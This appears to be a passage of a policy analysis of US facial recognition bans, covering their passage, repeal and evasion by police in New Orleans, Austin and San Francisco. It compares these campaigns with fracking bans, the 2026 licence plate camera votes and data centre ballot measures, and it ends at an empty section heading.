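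Politicians mentioned crime in all three debates, but the timing of the rise in crime fits New Orleans well and Virginia and California less well. Virginia's legislators talked about particular murders rather than a trend, and in California the pressure came from news reports about shop thefts. Rising crime also can't explain why most cities kept their bans. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) notes that most large American cities had a spike in violence at around the same time, yet Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco left their bans alone. In Portland, Oregon, the mayor asked the public to help "unmask" people who had committed violence at demonstrations, four months after the city's ban on private use took effect, but the council still did not repeal either ordinance.

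The end date was the deciding factor only in California and Baltimore. It is the clearest of the five causes because we can see from the Senate's vote what would have happened without it.

New officials made a difference in New Orleans, where five of the seven council members had taken office since the ban passed. But the newcomers disagreed. Green, King and Thomas voted to lift the ban, while Morrell and Harris voted to keep it. Virginia is a better test of whether new officials explain the reversals. Republicans had won control of the House in November 2021, but the Senate had not been up for election, so most of the senators who voted for SB 741 had voted for the moratorium a year earlier. Either they had changed their minds or they had never been much attached to the amendment, which they had passed in a hurry.

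Virginia's legislators used improved accuracy scores as the basis for a condition in their law. In New Orleans, Green relied instead on a police policy that required several people to check each match. Organised vendors also mattered most in Virginia. In New Orleans, the mayor, the police and local businesses campaigned for repeal, and in California, police organisations opposed a new moratorium.

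Crime probably gave opponents of the bans their opportunity, and how much they could do with it depended on each law's circumstances. California's ban would expire unless renewed. Virginia's had passed with almost no debate, and police and sheriffs resented it. New Orleans's had ended searches that detectives were making, whereas police in San Francisco and Boston had said they weren't using the technology when their cities banned it.

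### What New Orleans police gained

New Orleans is the best-documented case of what a repeal achieved because of the reports that its council demanded in August 2022. Ng (2023) obtained nearly a year of these reports for *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'*. The police made 19 requests. They cancelled two because they had already identified the suspect, and two more were refused because the crimes did not qualify. Of the 15 searches that went ahead, all but one were for Black suspects. Nine searches found no match, three found the wrong person and three found a possible match that nobody had disproved. The first arrest came in September 2023, eleven months after the first search.

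One of the wrong matches shows how an error can get past the safeguards. In a homicide case, the state's analysts matched a picture from a tipster to a man who, detectives later learned, was not in the area at the time. The police had kept investigating, as their policy required, and arrested somebody else.

Morrell called the programme "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist". Green replied that solving one crime in ten years without abuse would be a victory. Figures could not settle this disagreement, because Green required only that the technology do some good, while Morrell recalled that supporters had called it essential to controlling violent crime.

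The low numbers reflect the rules more than the software. Officers had to try every other method of identification first, so they sent the state only their hardest cases, and the first search failed because the photograph was too poor. In a 2023 audit, investigators complained that the process took too long. New York's police, who had no such rules, made 9,850 requests in 2019 and got 2,510 possible matches, or about one in four. New Orleans made only 15 requests but got six possible matches, a higher rate than New York's.

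Fifteen searches are too few to show an effect on crime. Violent crime in New Orleans had fallen to historic lows by May 2025, but it had also fallen in much of the country. By then, the official process had helped with only one arrest. Jeff Asher, the council's consultant on crime data, told Ng that the technology might be useful in certain cases but was unlikely to change the trend.

Thaddeus Johnson of Georgia State University, a former police officer, studied many police departments and found that after they adopted facial recognition, their arrests of Black adults rose by 55 per cent and those of white adults fell by 21 per cent. He said he did not have enough data to show that the software was the cause. One possible explanation is that mugshot databases contain a disproportionate number of Black people, so a search is more likely to return a Black person's photo.

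### Borrowed searches in Austin and San Francisco

Austin's council tried to write a ban with no loopholes. Its 2020 resolution barred city staff from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. Austin detectives later learned that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had Clearview AI.

Emails MacMillan obtained show that between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers asked Leander police to run a face search at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whose name Austin detectives shared with each other. "That's him! Thank you very much," one detective wrote back. Clearview prohibits customers from sharing access outside their own agency and had begun to restrict how they export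 results, but an officer could still paste the pictures into an email.

San Francisco's police made at least five requests for facial recognition searches in 2020 and 2021. Four went to the regional intelligence centre or a neighbouring force, in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. None of the five returned a match. The department admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, and the city did nothing about it. A police spokesman would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone.

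The public knows about those five because the oversight half of the city's law makes the police list the surveillance technology they use in an annual report. Other uses would be harder to find. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, told MacMillan that San Francisco police commonly sent out fliers of wanted suspects, knowing that other agencies might run the pictures through facial recognition and send back a name. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Both men had reasons to say what they did, but the police would have no request to report if they used the method Boudin described.

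The director of the regional centre saw nothing wrong with volunteering results. He said that if his analysts identified a possible murder suspect, they were "not going to just sit on it".

Even so, the bans in these two cities probably reduced the number of searches. Austin's 13 known results are a minimum, and they came over about twenty months in a city of nearly a million people. Nobody has published how often Austin searched before 2020, but Minneapolis police made 237 searches in five years with no ban in place. Officers who have to know whom to ask, and who risk a reprimand, will presumably ask less often.

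Outside agencies also get data from city police. In June 2026 San Francisco police cut off access to their licence plate database after an audit found 299 searches made for federal or out-of-state agencies in about a year. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the same regional centre ran all of them. The police could find and stop these searches because they owned the database, but the city has no log to audit when the centre searches faces in someone else's database.

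### Project NOLA

In New Orleans the police got round the city's rules with the help of a charity. Bryan Lagarde, a former officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009 and built a network of about 5,000 cameras, which owners of homes, bars and churches volunteer to host. After a local woman left the group $87,000, he bought cameras that recognise faces from about 700 feet away. By 2025 some 200 of these were comparing passers-by with a watchlist that he maintained. When one found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

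The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that live facial recognition cameras had played a part in dozens of arrests since early 2023, including at least four of people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Under the city's 2022 ordinance, police who wanted a match had to send a still picture of a particular suspect to the state's analysts, two of whom had to agree on any match. The ordinance also barred police from using facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool". Officers left the matches out of most of the police reports that the newspaper obtained, and the department included none of these cases in its reports to the council.

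So the published figures, which both sides had argued over for two years, left out most uses of facial recognition in the city. Lagarde claimed at least 34 arrests, compared with one from the official process. Nobody can check his number or count the mistakes, because the group publishes only some of its cases.

The police and the district attorney argued that none of this broke the law because the department didn't own the cameras and had no contract with Lagarde. Williams compared him to a neighbour who looks out of the window, sees a crime and calls the police. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Ryan Calo, a law professor, said the arrangement looked more like a "shell game".

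Williams's comparison fails in the cases where police approached Lagarde first. In one, a detective investigating a stolen phone gave Lagarde stills of the thief. Lagarde used his software to find a possible name, which the detective checked against photographs on social media before getting a warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later a camera identified him in the French Quarter. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition.

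Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, switched off the app's alerts in April 2025, two months after reporters began asking for records. Project NOLA's staff kept passing locations to officers by phone, text and email. In December Lagarde described these to NPR as "unsolicited" tips. The word matters because even the city's 2020 ban had let detectives use results they had not requested.

Officers asked for many of the tips. Stanley describes emails, obtained by a privacy researcher, in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". The researcher filed a complaint, which the police dismissed, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search was not a "use" of facial recognition. The city has released no records from after November 2025, so Stanley is inferring, reasonably, that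 the searches continued into 2026.

After the exposure, council members Green and Thomas tried to legalize the practice by proposing an ordinance that would allow live facial recognition for missing people and 49 crimes. French (2025) reports in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that the crimes ranged from murder to purse snatching, and that police could either contract with Project NOLA or build their own system. Kirkpatrick preferred that police build their own, telling NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise."

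Violent crime was by now very low, unlike in 2022, and supporters relied on individual events rather than the crime rate. A driver had killed 14 people on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day, and ten prisoners had escaped from the city's jail in May. An outside review of the attack recommended drones and a better crime centre for the police, but not facial recognition.

The ordinance failed because it conflicted with a new state law on immigration. It barred police from using the data for immigration enforcement, but the state law, Act 399, made it a felony for local officials to refuse federal immigration agents' requests for cooperation. Morrell said he would vote no because an officer who obeyed the ordinance could go to prison under state law. After several postponements, Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition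 expansion* quotes his campaign as saying that the ordinance needed more study, including of the state law.

The cameras kept running after the campaigners won. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said that without a clearer prohibition, "we've defaulted to a private model". Lagarde says his hosts can unplug their cameras if he abuses their trust and that he would not help immigration agents. The ACLU responds that those agents could subpoena his data.

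### Who can enforce a ban?

Somebody other than the police has to be able to act when officers break the rules, and councils have disagreed about who. The council in Portland, Maine, banned government use of facial recognition in August 2020 but did not give residents a right to sue. Campaigners took a stronger version that included this right to a referendum that November, and voters approved it.

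San Francisco's experience suggests that a right to sue is not enough. Its ordinance had let residents sue since 2019, yet the city faced no consequences for its officers' five requests. The December 2019 amendment limited lawsuits to people affected by a violation, and they would have needed to know that someone had searched for their face. Police rarely mention the searches in their reports. In most places prosecutors don't have to tell defendants about them, because officials treat a match as a lead rather than evidence.

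A right to sue therefore depends on disclosure. San Francisco's annual report revealed violations but came long after the searches, and New Orleans's quarterly reports contained only what the police decided to count. A better clause would define "use" to include any request to an outside body, public or private. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes such a definition in both the lapsed moratorium and AB 1034, which would also have let people seek a court order against the police. That definition would have left the New Orleans department little room to dismiss the researcher's complaint.

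Brian Hofer, who helped write San Francisco's ban, told MacMillan that the city's police "have repeatedly violated it and stronger consequences are needed." Austin's police responded to the same evidence by promising an internal investigation.

San Francisco's voters have since weakened the oversight that exposed the five requests. Proposition E of March 2024 gave the police up to a year to try a new technology and changed the rules for using it afterwards. The Board of Supervisors noted in a 2026 ordinance that the police, who had finished a trial of electronic location trackers, could keep using them "unless the Board adopts an ordinance that disapproves the Policy".

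Technologies that once needed the supervisors' approval are now allowed unless the supervisors act. The same kind of change ended California's moratorium, and this one has no end date. It does not apply to facial recognition, which the ordinance still forbids outright, so the ban has proved more durable than the approval process in the same ordinance.

### What stands in December 2026

| Place | Position |
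|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban in force; oversight loosened in 2024 |
| Oakland, Berkeley | Bans, no known repeal |
| Boston, Cambridge, Somerville | Bans, no known repeal |
| Minneapolis | Ban, no known repeal |
| Portland, Oregon | Bans on city and business use, both listed by the city in March 2026 |
| Portland, Maine | Voters' ban, no known repeal |
| Austin | Ban, no known repeal; police evaded it |
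| Vermont | Moratorium on police use, with an exception for child sex crimes |
| Milwaukee | Police chief's directive, in place in September 2026 |
| New Orleans | Searches allowed for violent crimes since 2022 |
| Virginia | Rules permitting use since July 2022 |
| California | No statewide rule since January 2023 |

For several of these cities, the evidence that the ban lasted is a lack of news about a repeal, though a repeal in Boston or Oakland would probably have drawn as much attention as New Orleans's did. San Francisco's law is under the most visible pressure. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) describes Supervisor Matt Dorsey's attempt to change the law and confirms that it still included the facial recognition ban.

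*As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (Security Industry Association, July 2022) presented New Orleans as the leading example of cities turning against bans. No other large city is known to have followed New Orleans. Restrictions on live use have spread a little, because the rules that replaced or prevented bans often include one. By May 2025 the trade association counted four states (Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia) and at least 19 cities in other states that barred their own police from identifying people in live video. New Orleans also had a rule against doing this, although cameras there were being used for it.

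## Which factors predicted success?

An explanation that fits one of these places often doesn't fit the next. Detroit's campaign seems to have failed because police already used facial recognition, but campaigners won in Minneapolis, where police used it too. The table compares fourteen of the better-documented campaigns. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to fill the cell.

| Campaign | Police use at the time | Exposure or protest | Supporters | Main opposition | Scope | Time limit | Outcome | Status in 2026 |
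|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (city, 2019) | None, by police account | None recent | 27 groups | Police sought amendments | City departments; sheriff exempt | None | Passed 8–1 | In force; police broke it at least five times |
| Oakland (city, 2019) | No software of their own | None recent | Privacy commission, local groups | Chief wanted to keep searches | City departments | None | Passed 8–0 | No known repeal |
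| California (state, 2019) | None known on body cameras | None recent | ACLU; over 50 groups by 2023 | Police organisations | Police body cameras | End of 2022 | Passed | Lapsed |
| Springfield (city, 2020) | None | None recent | Council sponsor; others unclear | Police commissioner, mayor | City use | Until council approves a policy | Passed 11–2 | No known repeal |
| Portland, Oregon (city, 2020) | None reported | Protests | Local coalition, national groups | Amazon, banks, trade groups | City agencies and businesses | City ban only: until a privacy framework | Passed unanimously | Both bans in force |
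| Detroit (city, 2020) | Owned a system | Protests, two wrongful arrests | Local groups | Police chief, mayor | Police software contract | Not applicable | Failed 6–3 | Searches continue under a court settlement |
| New York (city, 2020) | Routine since 2011 | Protests | Local groups | Police, mayor | Police use | Not applicable | No ban; disclosure law | Police still search |
| New Orleans (city, 2020) | Borrowed searches | Police admission | Eye on Surveillance, ACLU | Police superintendent | City use | None | Passed 6–1 | Partly repealed in 2022 |
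| Minneapolis (city, 2021) | Borrowed searches | Protests, earlier police denial | POSTME coalition, ACLU | Little in public | City departments | None | Passed 13–0 | No known repeal |
| Virginia (state, 2021) | Some departments | Norfolk's secret trial | One sponsor, then both parties | Little; sheriffs misread the bill | Local and campus police | Until legislature authorises use | Passed unanimously | Replaced by rules in 2022 |
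| Colorado (state, 2021) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Sheriffs, police chiefs, a state agency | State and local agencies | Unclear | Failed 12–0 in committee | No ban |
| Baltimore (city, 2021) | Outside the law's reach | Unclear | Unclear | Security Industry Association, businesses | Businesses and residents, not police | End of 2022 | Passed 13–2 | Lapsed |
| West Lafayette (city, 2021) | Rare, through state agencies | None | One councillor, a student leader | Police chief, mayor | City government | None | Passed 5–4, then vetoed | Never took effect |
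| Milwaukee (police order, 2026) | Borrowed searches | Police admission, immigration crackdown | ACLU, civic groups, most of the council | Mayor; police until the chief gave way | Police department | At least until a formal policy | Chief banned use | In place in September |

The factors that helped a ban pass often did not help it last. Ten of the fourteen campaigns won a restriction that took effect, but by 2026 four of those ten had lapsed or been reversed by a later vote.

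### Comparing similar campaigns

Minneapolis and Detroit voted less than five months apart, after the same summer of protests, and police in both cities were already running facial recognition searches. Detroit's campaigners had stronger evidence of harm but still lost. However, Detroit's police also owned their system, used it openly and defended it in public, and the council was voting on a contract rather than an ordinance.

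The New Orleans police superintendent also argued against a ban in front of the council, which passed it 6–1, so a chief's opposition can't explain Detroit's result by itself. But New Orleans police, like Minneapolis police, had other agencies run searches for them and denied using the technology, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. Milwaukee comes closest to separating them. Police there kept having other agencies run searches for ten months after admitting to it, so relying on other agencies evidently isn't enough to make a practice easy to stop.

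Virginia's Senate voted for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2021 and for its replacement a year later, with no Senate election in between. The stricter 2021 bill had surprised its opponents, but they came prepared in 2022. Control of the House had also changed, so the opponents' preparation may not explain everything. Still, the unanimous 2021 vote was poor evidence of how many legislators would defend the law once someone attacked it.

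New Orleans has considered the question three times. It banned government facial recognition in 2020, after a scandal and when murders were low. A council of mostly new members loosened the ban in 2022, when homicides were rising. In 2025 crime was low again and the Project NOLA scandal was larger than the first, but the council considered legalising live use rather than tightening the law. That ordinance failed mainly over immigration law. Low crime and a scandal were therefore not enough to produce a stricter law. One possible explanation is that a scandal improves the chances of whichever draft is ready. In 2020 a council member had already drafted a ban when the scandal broke, while in 2025 the council had a draft that would have helped the police.

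Portland and Baltimore both passed restrictions on businesses' use of facial recognition, by wide margins and over opposition from the same trade association. Portland's business ban had no end date and survived, while Baltimore's had one and expired. This is the cleanest of the four comparisons, but the end date may partly reflect doubts on Baltimore's council, which would also have made renewal less likely. Baltimore's law also did not cover the police, so people who mainly feared police searches had little reason to defend it later.

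### What helped a ban to pass

Low police use predicted the outcome in some cities. Police in San Francisco, Oakland, Springfield and Portland made little use of facial recognition, and those cities banned it, while police in Detroit and New York relied on it and kept it. Other cities didn't fit this pattern. Police in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Milwaukee were obtaining searches but lost access to them, and police in West Lafayette kept access even though they hardly ever searched. A narrower pattern holds for every city in the table, since none took away a system that its own police had bought and ran openly. Virginia is an exception at state level, because its moratorium covered departments that shared a regional system.

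Scandals or protests preceded the restrictions in Minneapolis, New Orleans, Virginia and Milwaukee, but Detroit and New York also had protests and passed no ban. The earliest bans passed without either. A scandal or protest therefore seems to have been necessary only where a ban would have taken a tool away from the police, and even there it was not always enough.

Coalition size does not reliably predict success. Broad support coincided with success in San Francisco, which had a coalition of 27 groups, in Milwaukee, which had a crowded hearing, and in Portland. But Virginia's moratorium passed without much of a campaign, and California's AB 1034 failed in 2023 despite support from more than 50 groups. An elected sponsor seems closer to a requirement, since each winning council with a detailed record had one. It was not sufficient, however, as West Lafayette's persistent sponsor lost repeatedly.

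Opposition from police leaders could explain the failures in Detroit, New York, West Lafayette and Colorado, but Springfield, Oakland and New Orleans passed laws despite it. Company opposition alone did not stop any measure in the table, though companies led the opposition only in Portland and Baltimore.

The usual claim that bans are easier to pass in cities than in states is hard to check, because nobody has counted the local campaigns that lost, so we don't know what share of serious campaigns won. Local governments passed far more bans than states did, but there are thousands of local governments and only fifty states, and Vermont, Virginia and Maine all enacted bans or near-bans that bound local police. Legislatures also passed narrow limits more readily than broad bans. Policing Project's *The growing world of face recognition legislation* (2019) reports that California followed New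 Hampshire and Oregon when it kept facial recognition off police body cameras in 2019.

### What helped a ban to last

The size of the original majority did not predict how long a law would survive. Virginia's passed without a dissenting vote, Baltimore's 13–2 and New Orleans's 6–1, and none of the three is intact. San Francisco's passed by a similar margin and still stands. Across the ten restrictions, time limits and what the police gave up were better predictors of survival.

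| Kind of restriction | Still in force | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | 0 of 2 | California and Baltimore lapsed |
| No fixed date; police were getting searches | 2 of 4 | Minneapolis and Milwaukee stand; New Orleans and Virginia do not |
| No fixed date; police were using it little or not at all | 4 of 4 | San Francisco, Oakland, Springfield, Portland |

The table's pattern makes sense, because detectives who have lost a working tool can describe cases they might have solved and have a reason to keep asking for it back. But luck alone would produce the pattern about one time in five. If police use had no effect on survival, and two of the eight laws without a fixed date were going to fall anyway, there would be 28 possible pairs, and in six of them both laws would come from the four places where police were searching.

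Minneapolis deserves the most attention because its police had relied on facial recognition searches, yet its ban has lasted nearly six years. Milwaukee's order is a weak example of a restriction that survived, since it is less than a year old and the police chief can withdraw it without a vote.

Exposure may even have made the laws less durable. Virginia's moratorium and New Orleans's ban both followed a scandal, took searches away from the police, and fell within two years. Lawmakers angry with the police may vote for a ban they would not otherwise have wanted, then stop supporting it as their anger fades. But Minneapolis's ban did not fall that quickly, although the same conditions applied there and the city had the biggest protests.

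### How much fourteen cases can prove

No one appears to have published a statistical study of which places adopted facial recognition bans. The closest work is a qualitative study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), which built timelines for 40 campaigns against software ranging from hiring tools to welfare formulas. It found that the owners had abandoned 24 of the systems. The study divided the process into six phases, from discovery of the system to its "death", and listed seven factors that seemed to matter, including public awareness and the regulatory environment.

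That study usefully includes 16 campaigns that had not succeeded. But its 24 successes out of 40 aren't a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly for having enough documents to reconstruct them, and stopped adding cases when no new themes appeared. The fourteen campaigns here have the same weakness. Reporters cover bans and dramatic defeats like Detroit's, but a proposal that a council member drops after one phone call from the police chief leaves almost no record, and there may be many such proposals.

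Low police use, weak opposition and an easy vote also tend to occur in the same city, because police have less reason to fight for a technology they don't use, and a council gives up little by banning it. Springfield and West Lafayette are useful exceptions, because police leaders there fought for facial recognition even though their officers rarely or never used it, but two small cities aren't enough to establish a general rule.

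Cities also copied one another, and the same organisers often campaigned in several of them. If one campaign spreads to eight neighbouring councils, its success in the eighth is not new evidence that the argument works elsewhere.

### The test that New York's fracking bans allowed

Fracking means pumping liquid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. While New York State spent six years reviewing its rules for new gas wells, towns began using their zoning powers to keep the wells out. *Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin, 2017) covers all 994 of the state's towns and cities, of which 164 passed a ban or moratorium between March 2010 and July 2013. Dokshin could therefore compare the places that acted with the 830 that did not. The record on facial recognition lacks similar data on places that did not act.

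He used an event history model, which estimates a town's hazard: the chance that a town which has not yet acted will do so in the next period. In simplified form, the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX + γA(t))

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that all towns share at time t, X stands for the town's characteristics, and A(t) is the number of other places in the same county that have already acted. The coefficients β and γ are estimated from the data. The estimate of γ was 0.117, so each earlier ban in the county multiplied a town's hazard by e to the power 0.117, or about 1.12, and five earlier bans multiplied it by about 1.8. The model can therefore be used to measure copying, which gets in the way when we compare a handful of cities by eye.

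Only three of the 65 places within ten miles of a proposed well passed a ban. The rate at which places passed bans rose with distance from the wells, peaked at about 40 miles and then declined. Dokshin argues that landowners near the wells expected lease payments and royalties and organised in favour of drilling, while people somewhat further away saw the risks and had no money at stake. When he replaced distance with direct measures, towns above the gas-bearing rock were far more likely to act, and a landowners' coalition in the county cut the rate by about half.

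Politics mattered more as the issue became better known. At first, the Green Party vote predicted which towns would act, but that effect disappeared after about two years. The effect of the Democratic vote started near zero and grew month by month. A study that averaged over the whole period would have missed these changes.

Other researchers studied the same bans and got somewhat different results. Hall, Shultz and Stephenson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Local Fracking Bans*, also found that education and neighbours' decisions mattered, but so did poverty, whereas Dokshin found no effect of unemployment. *No Fracking Way* separates bans from moratoria, which Dokshin had counted together. Risk to drinking water and a lack of earlier drilling predicted bans, while residents' environmental and political preferences were the main predictors of moratoria. Even with more than a hundred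 adoptions to study, the factors that appeared to predict success depended on what researchers measured and how they defined success.

A similar study of facial recognition would follow every American city with its own police force, month by month from May 2019. It would need to record whether officers were running facial recognition searches, whether they owned the system, and which neighbours had acted. Use by police would be the hardest to establish, because police in New Orleans and Minneapolis had denied using the technology. The small number of bans would also limit the study. A common rule of thumb for such models is about ten adoptions per factor, so 23 local bans could support only two factors, compared with the dozen or so that Dokshin used with 164 adoptions.

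The first wave of facial recognition bans seems to follow the same pattern as fracking. Detroit's police had a stake in the technology, as landowners did in gas wells, while San Francisco was more like a town far from any well. But this is an analogy between two movements, and the fracking data can't confirm that the pattern holds for facial recognition.

### Licence plate cameras as a fresh test

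The explanations above are based on the same cases they explain, so the 2026 votes on automated licence plate readers are a somewhat fairer test of them. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and record each plate with the time and place. Most of the recent disputes concern Flock Safety, a company whose customers can search data from one another's cameras.

By the end of August, 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in that month alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The count comes from Secure Justice, Brian Hofer's organisation, which campaigns against the cameras. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes pauses and contracts that a city did not renew, so many entries are not bans. Flock replied that new city customers outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, and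 that more than 5,000 communities used its products. On those figures only about one customer in 25 had left. (CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) attributes more than 200 terminations in August to the same group, which looks like the running total.)

On 16 November 2026, San Diego's council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of 500 Flock cameras on the city's streetlights. It had approved the cameras in 2023 and several times since. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster KPBS that a group in the campaign reposted, says a majority had voted to continue the contract only five months earlier. On 12 November, news broke that police had allegedly used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a woman he was involved with. The next day Mayor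 Todd Gloria, who had said in October that limiting the cameras would make life easier for criminals, promised not to veto a vote against them and said that "safeguards alone are not enough."

The exposure and the preparation both fit the facial recognition cases well. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted article from The San Diego Union-Tribune, traces the campaign's coalition to an earlier fight over 3,000 streetlight cameras, which were switched off in 2020. The city also had an oversight ordinance that let the council cancel any surveillance technology at a yearly review, and the council president moved that review up from December. San Diego's council could therefore switch the system off, whereas Detroit's could vote only on a maintenance contract. Most officers lost access by noon the next day, and on 20 November Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its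 services.

San Diego's cameras were already in use, but that did not protect them, which counts against one of the stronger patterns in the earlier cases. This may be partly because cities usually rent these systems. A council that ends a subscription loses less money than Detroit would have lost by abandoning software it had bought, and San Diego's hardware supplier agreed to remove the cameras for free.

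Fresno's result was closer to Detroit's. On 3 December its council voted unanimously for a $26.6 million agreement with Axon, the body-camera maker, that includes 88 plate readers to replace Flock's. *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (Morano, 2026) reports that residents had campaigned for almost a year and objected to Axon's cameras as well. Council member Mike Karbassi said he could not "take away a tool that has been used for a long time". The campaign got rid of Flock but not the technology, and its only other gain is that the council must vote on rules for the cameras before anyone turns them on.

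Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, faced the same choice in September. Its council rejected a contract with Motorola for 24 cameras to replace its 34 from Flock, with four members against and one abstaining, according to Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*. Both cities had running cameras, organised opponents and a police chief who wanted to keep the cameras, so none of those factors explains why they decided differently. Fresno's council had already backed facial recognition at its City Hall that March, which suggests that the members' existing views mattered more.

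Providence, Rhode Island, shows again how much a mayor's veto can matter. Its council voted 9–3 on 3 December to ban plate readers, and Mayor Brett Smiley promised a veto, which he had not issued by 5 December. An override takes ten votes, one more than the ban received (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras*, 2026). The state's police chiefs backed the mayor. Smiley is leaving office (The Providence Focal, *Providence Residents Divided on Flock Camera Ban as Mayor Smiley Prepares Veto*, 2026), so campaigners may get another chance under his successor.

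The text under debate in Providence covers any "software, database, or related system" that searches or shares license plate data for investigations, as quoted in *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting* (Ahlquist, 2026). That wording might be broad enough to cover borrowing another city's cameras for searches, which many facial recognition bans failed to stop.

In November, the city council in nearby New Bedford, Massachusetts, voted 8–3 to override its mayor's veto of a ban on Flock license plate cameras (Providence Focal, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026). The city's contract had already expired and its cameras had been off since August, so the ban took away nothing that police were still using. Providence would have to switch off a working system. This difference fits the older pattern, but two cities are weak evidence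 for it.

Cities and states again differed. While California's cities were leaving Flock, the state legislature failed for the fifth year running to regulate plate readers. SB 1013 would have limited what police could use the data for, restricted sharing with national databases and ordered random audits. It passed the state Senate, but the Assembly's majority leader stopped it before a vote on 31 August, the last day of the session. Nearly 40 police agencies and unions opposed the bill, even after its author replaced a requirement to delete data after 30 days with one to archive it after 60. As in West Lafayette, weakening the proposal did not win over its opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom might also have vetoed it, as he had a similar bill the year before.

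These four or five votes suggest that some of the earlier explanations were too specific to facial recognition, especially the idea that councils rarely remove technology police already use. But the votes are too few to generalize from, and they are not fully independent tests, because Hofer and the ACLU worked on both technologies and cities were again watching one another.

### What immigration enforcement added

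Fear of federal immigration agents gave council members a reason to oppose the cameras without accusing their own police. John Miki of Albany's council wanted officers to have "the right tools" but voted against the contract. He said residents distrusted the companies and others who might get hold of the data, and that this was "not a lack of trust in our department." A police chief can answer doubts about officers with training and audits, but it is much harder to promise what another agency will do with shared records. California's police had already broken such promises. CalMatters found that departments across Southern California repeatedly shared plate data with immigration agencies, although state law forbids it.

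Fear of federal immigration access also seems to have widened the movement. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports an ACLU count of more than 55 localities that ended Flock contracts over this concern in the year to July 2026. Immigrant groups had made a similar argument in San Francisco and Oakland in 2019, but it was one concern among many. In Milwaukee and Albany it was near the centre of the debate.

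Supporters of California's bill made the same argument, but the bill failed even though Democrats dominate both chambers there. The argument also does not fully explain the August surge, since cities had other complaints, about cost and about officers who had used the cameras to stalk women.

Roughly speaking, immigration fears helped produce a majority against the cameras in San Diego, and police misuse made that majority veto-proof. Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras several times, turned against them in October because families feared that immigration agents were using the data. Raul Campillo did the same in November, after the story about the tracked officer. By KPBS's count, Campillo's switch gave opponents six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto by the mayor. Without him they had five, including Whitburn.

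## Do the lessons carry over to restricting frontier AI?

In San Diego and Albany, as in the earlier fights over facial recognition, councils were deciding what their own police could use. Most proposals to restrict frontier AI are harder to pass, because a legislature would have to tell a private company what it may build or sell. The lessons from facial recognition carry over fairly well to local fights over data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, but less well to laws on AI developers.

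### How people voted on data centres

On 3 November 2026, nearly every local ballot measure on data centres went against the industry. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and 21 of them were in Ohio (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Voters in Sunbury and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville and Piqua banned all data centres. The Sunbury measure could put a $2 billion Amazon project at risk (EconoTimes, *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026).

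Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, instead counts 42 questions in 39 places and eight states, with no wins for the industry. If his eight states are among CNBC's ten, he left out at least two of CNBC's measures and included at least three that CNBC did not count. His list can't include Harwood, because that would have been a win for the industry. He also counted seven advisory questions that invited voters to support development, while CNBC described its 41 as measures that would restrict construction. On either count, the restrictive side lost at most one contest.

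The margins were wide in conservative places too. The median vote for the restrictive side was 77 per cent, and 29 of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results had voted Republican. The facial recognition bans, by contrast, passed mostly in liberal cities.

But people voted mainly on the data centres themselves. Trapnell lists worries about water and electricity, noise from cooling systems and generators, and land use. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may have no view on AI models. Places that hold such votes have probably already organised against a project, so the results don't measure national opinion. A Bowling Green State University poll from October is better evidence of opinion in one state. It found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

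### What the data centre study found

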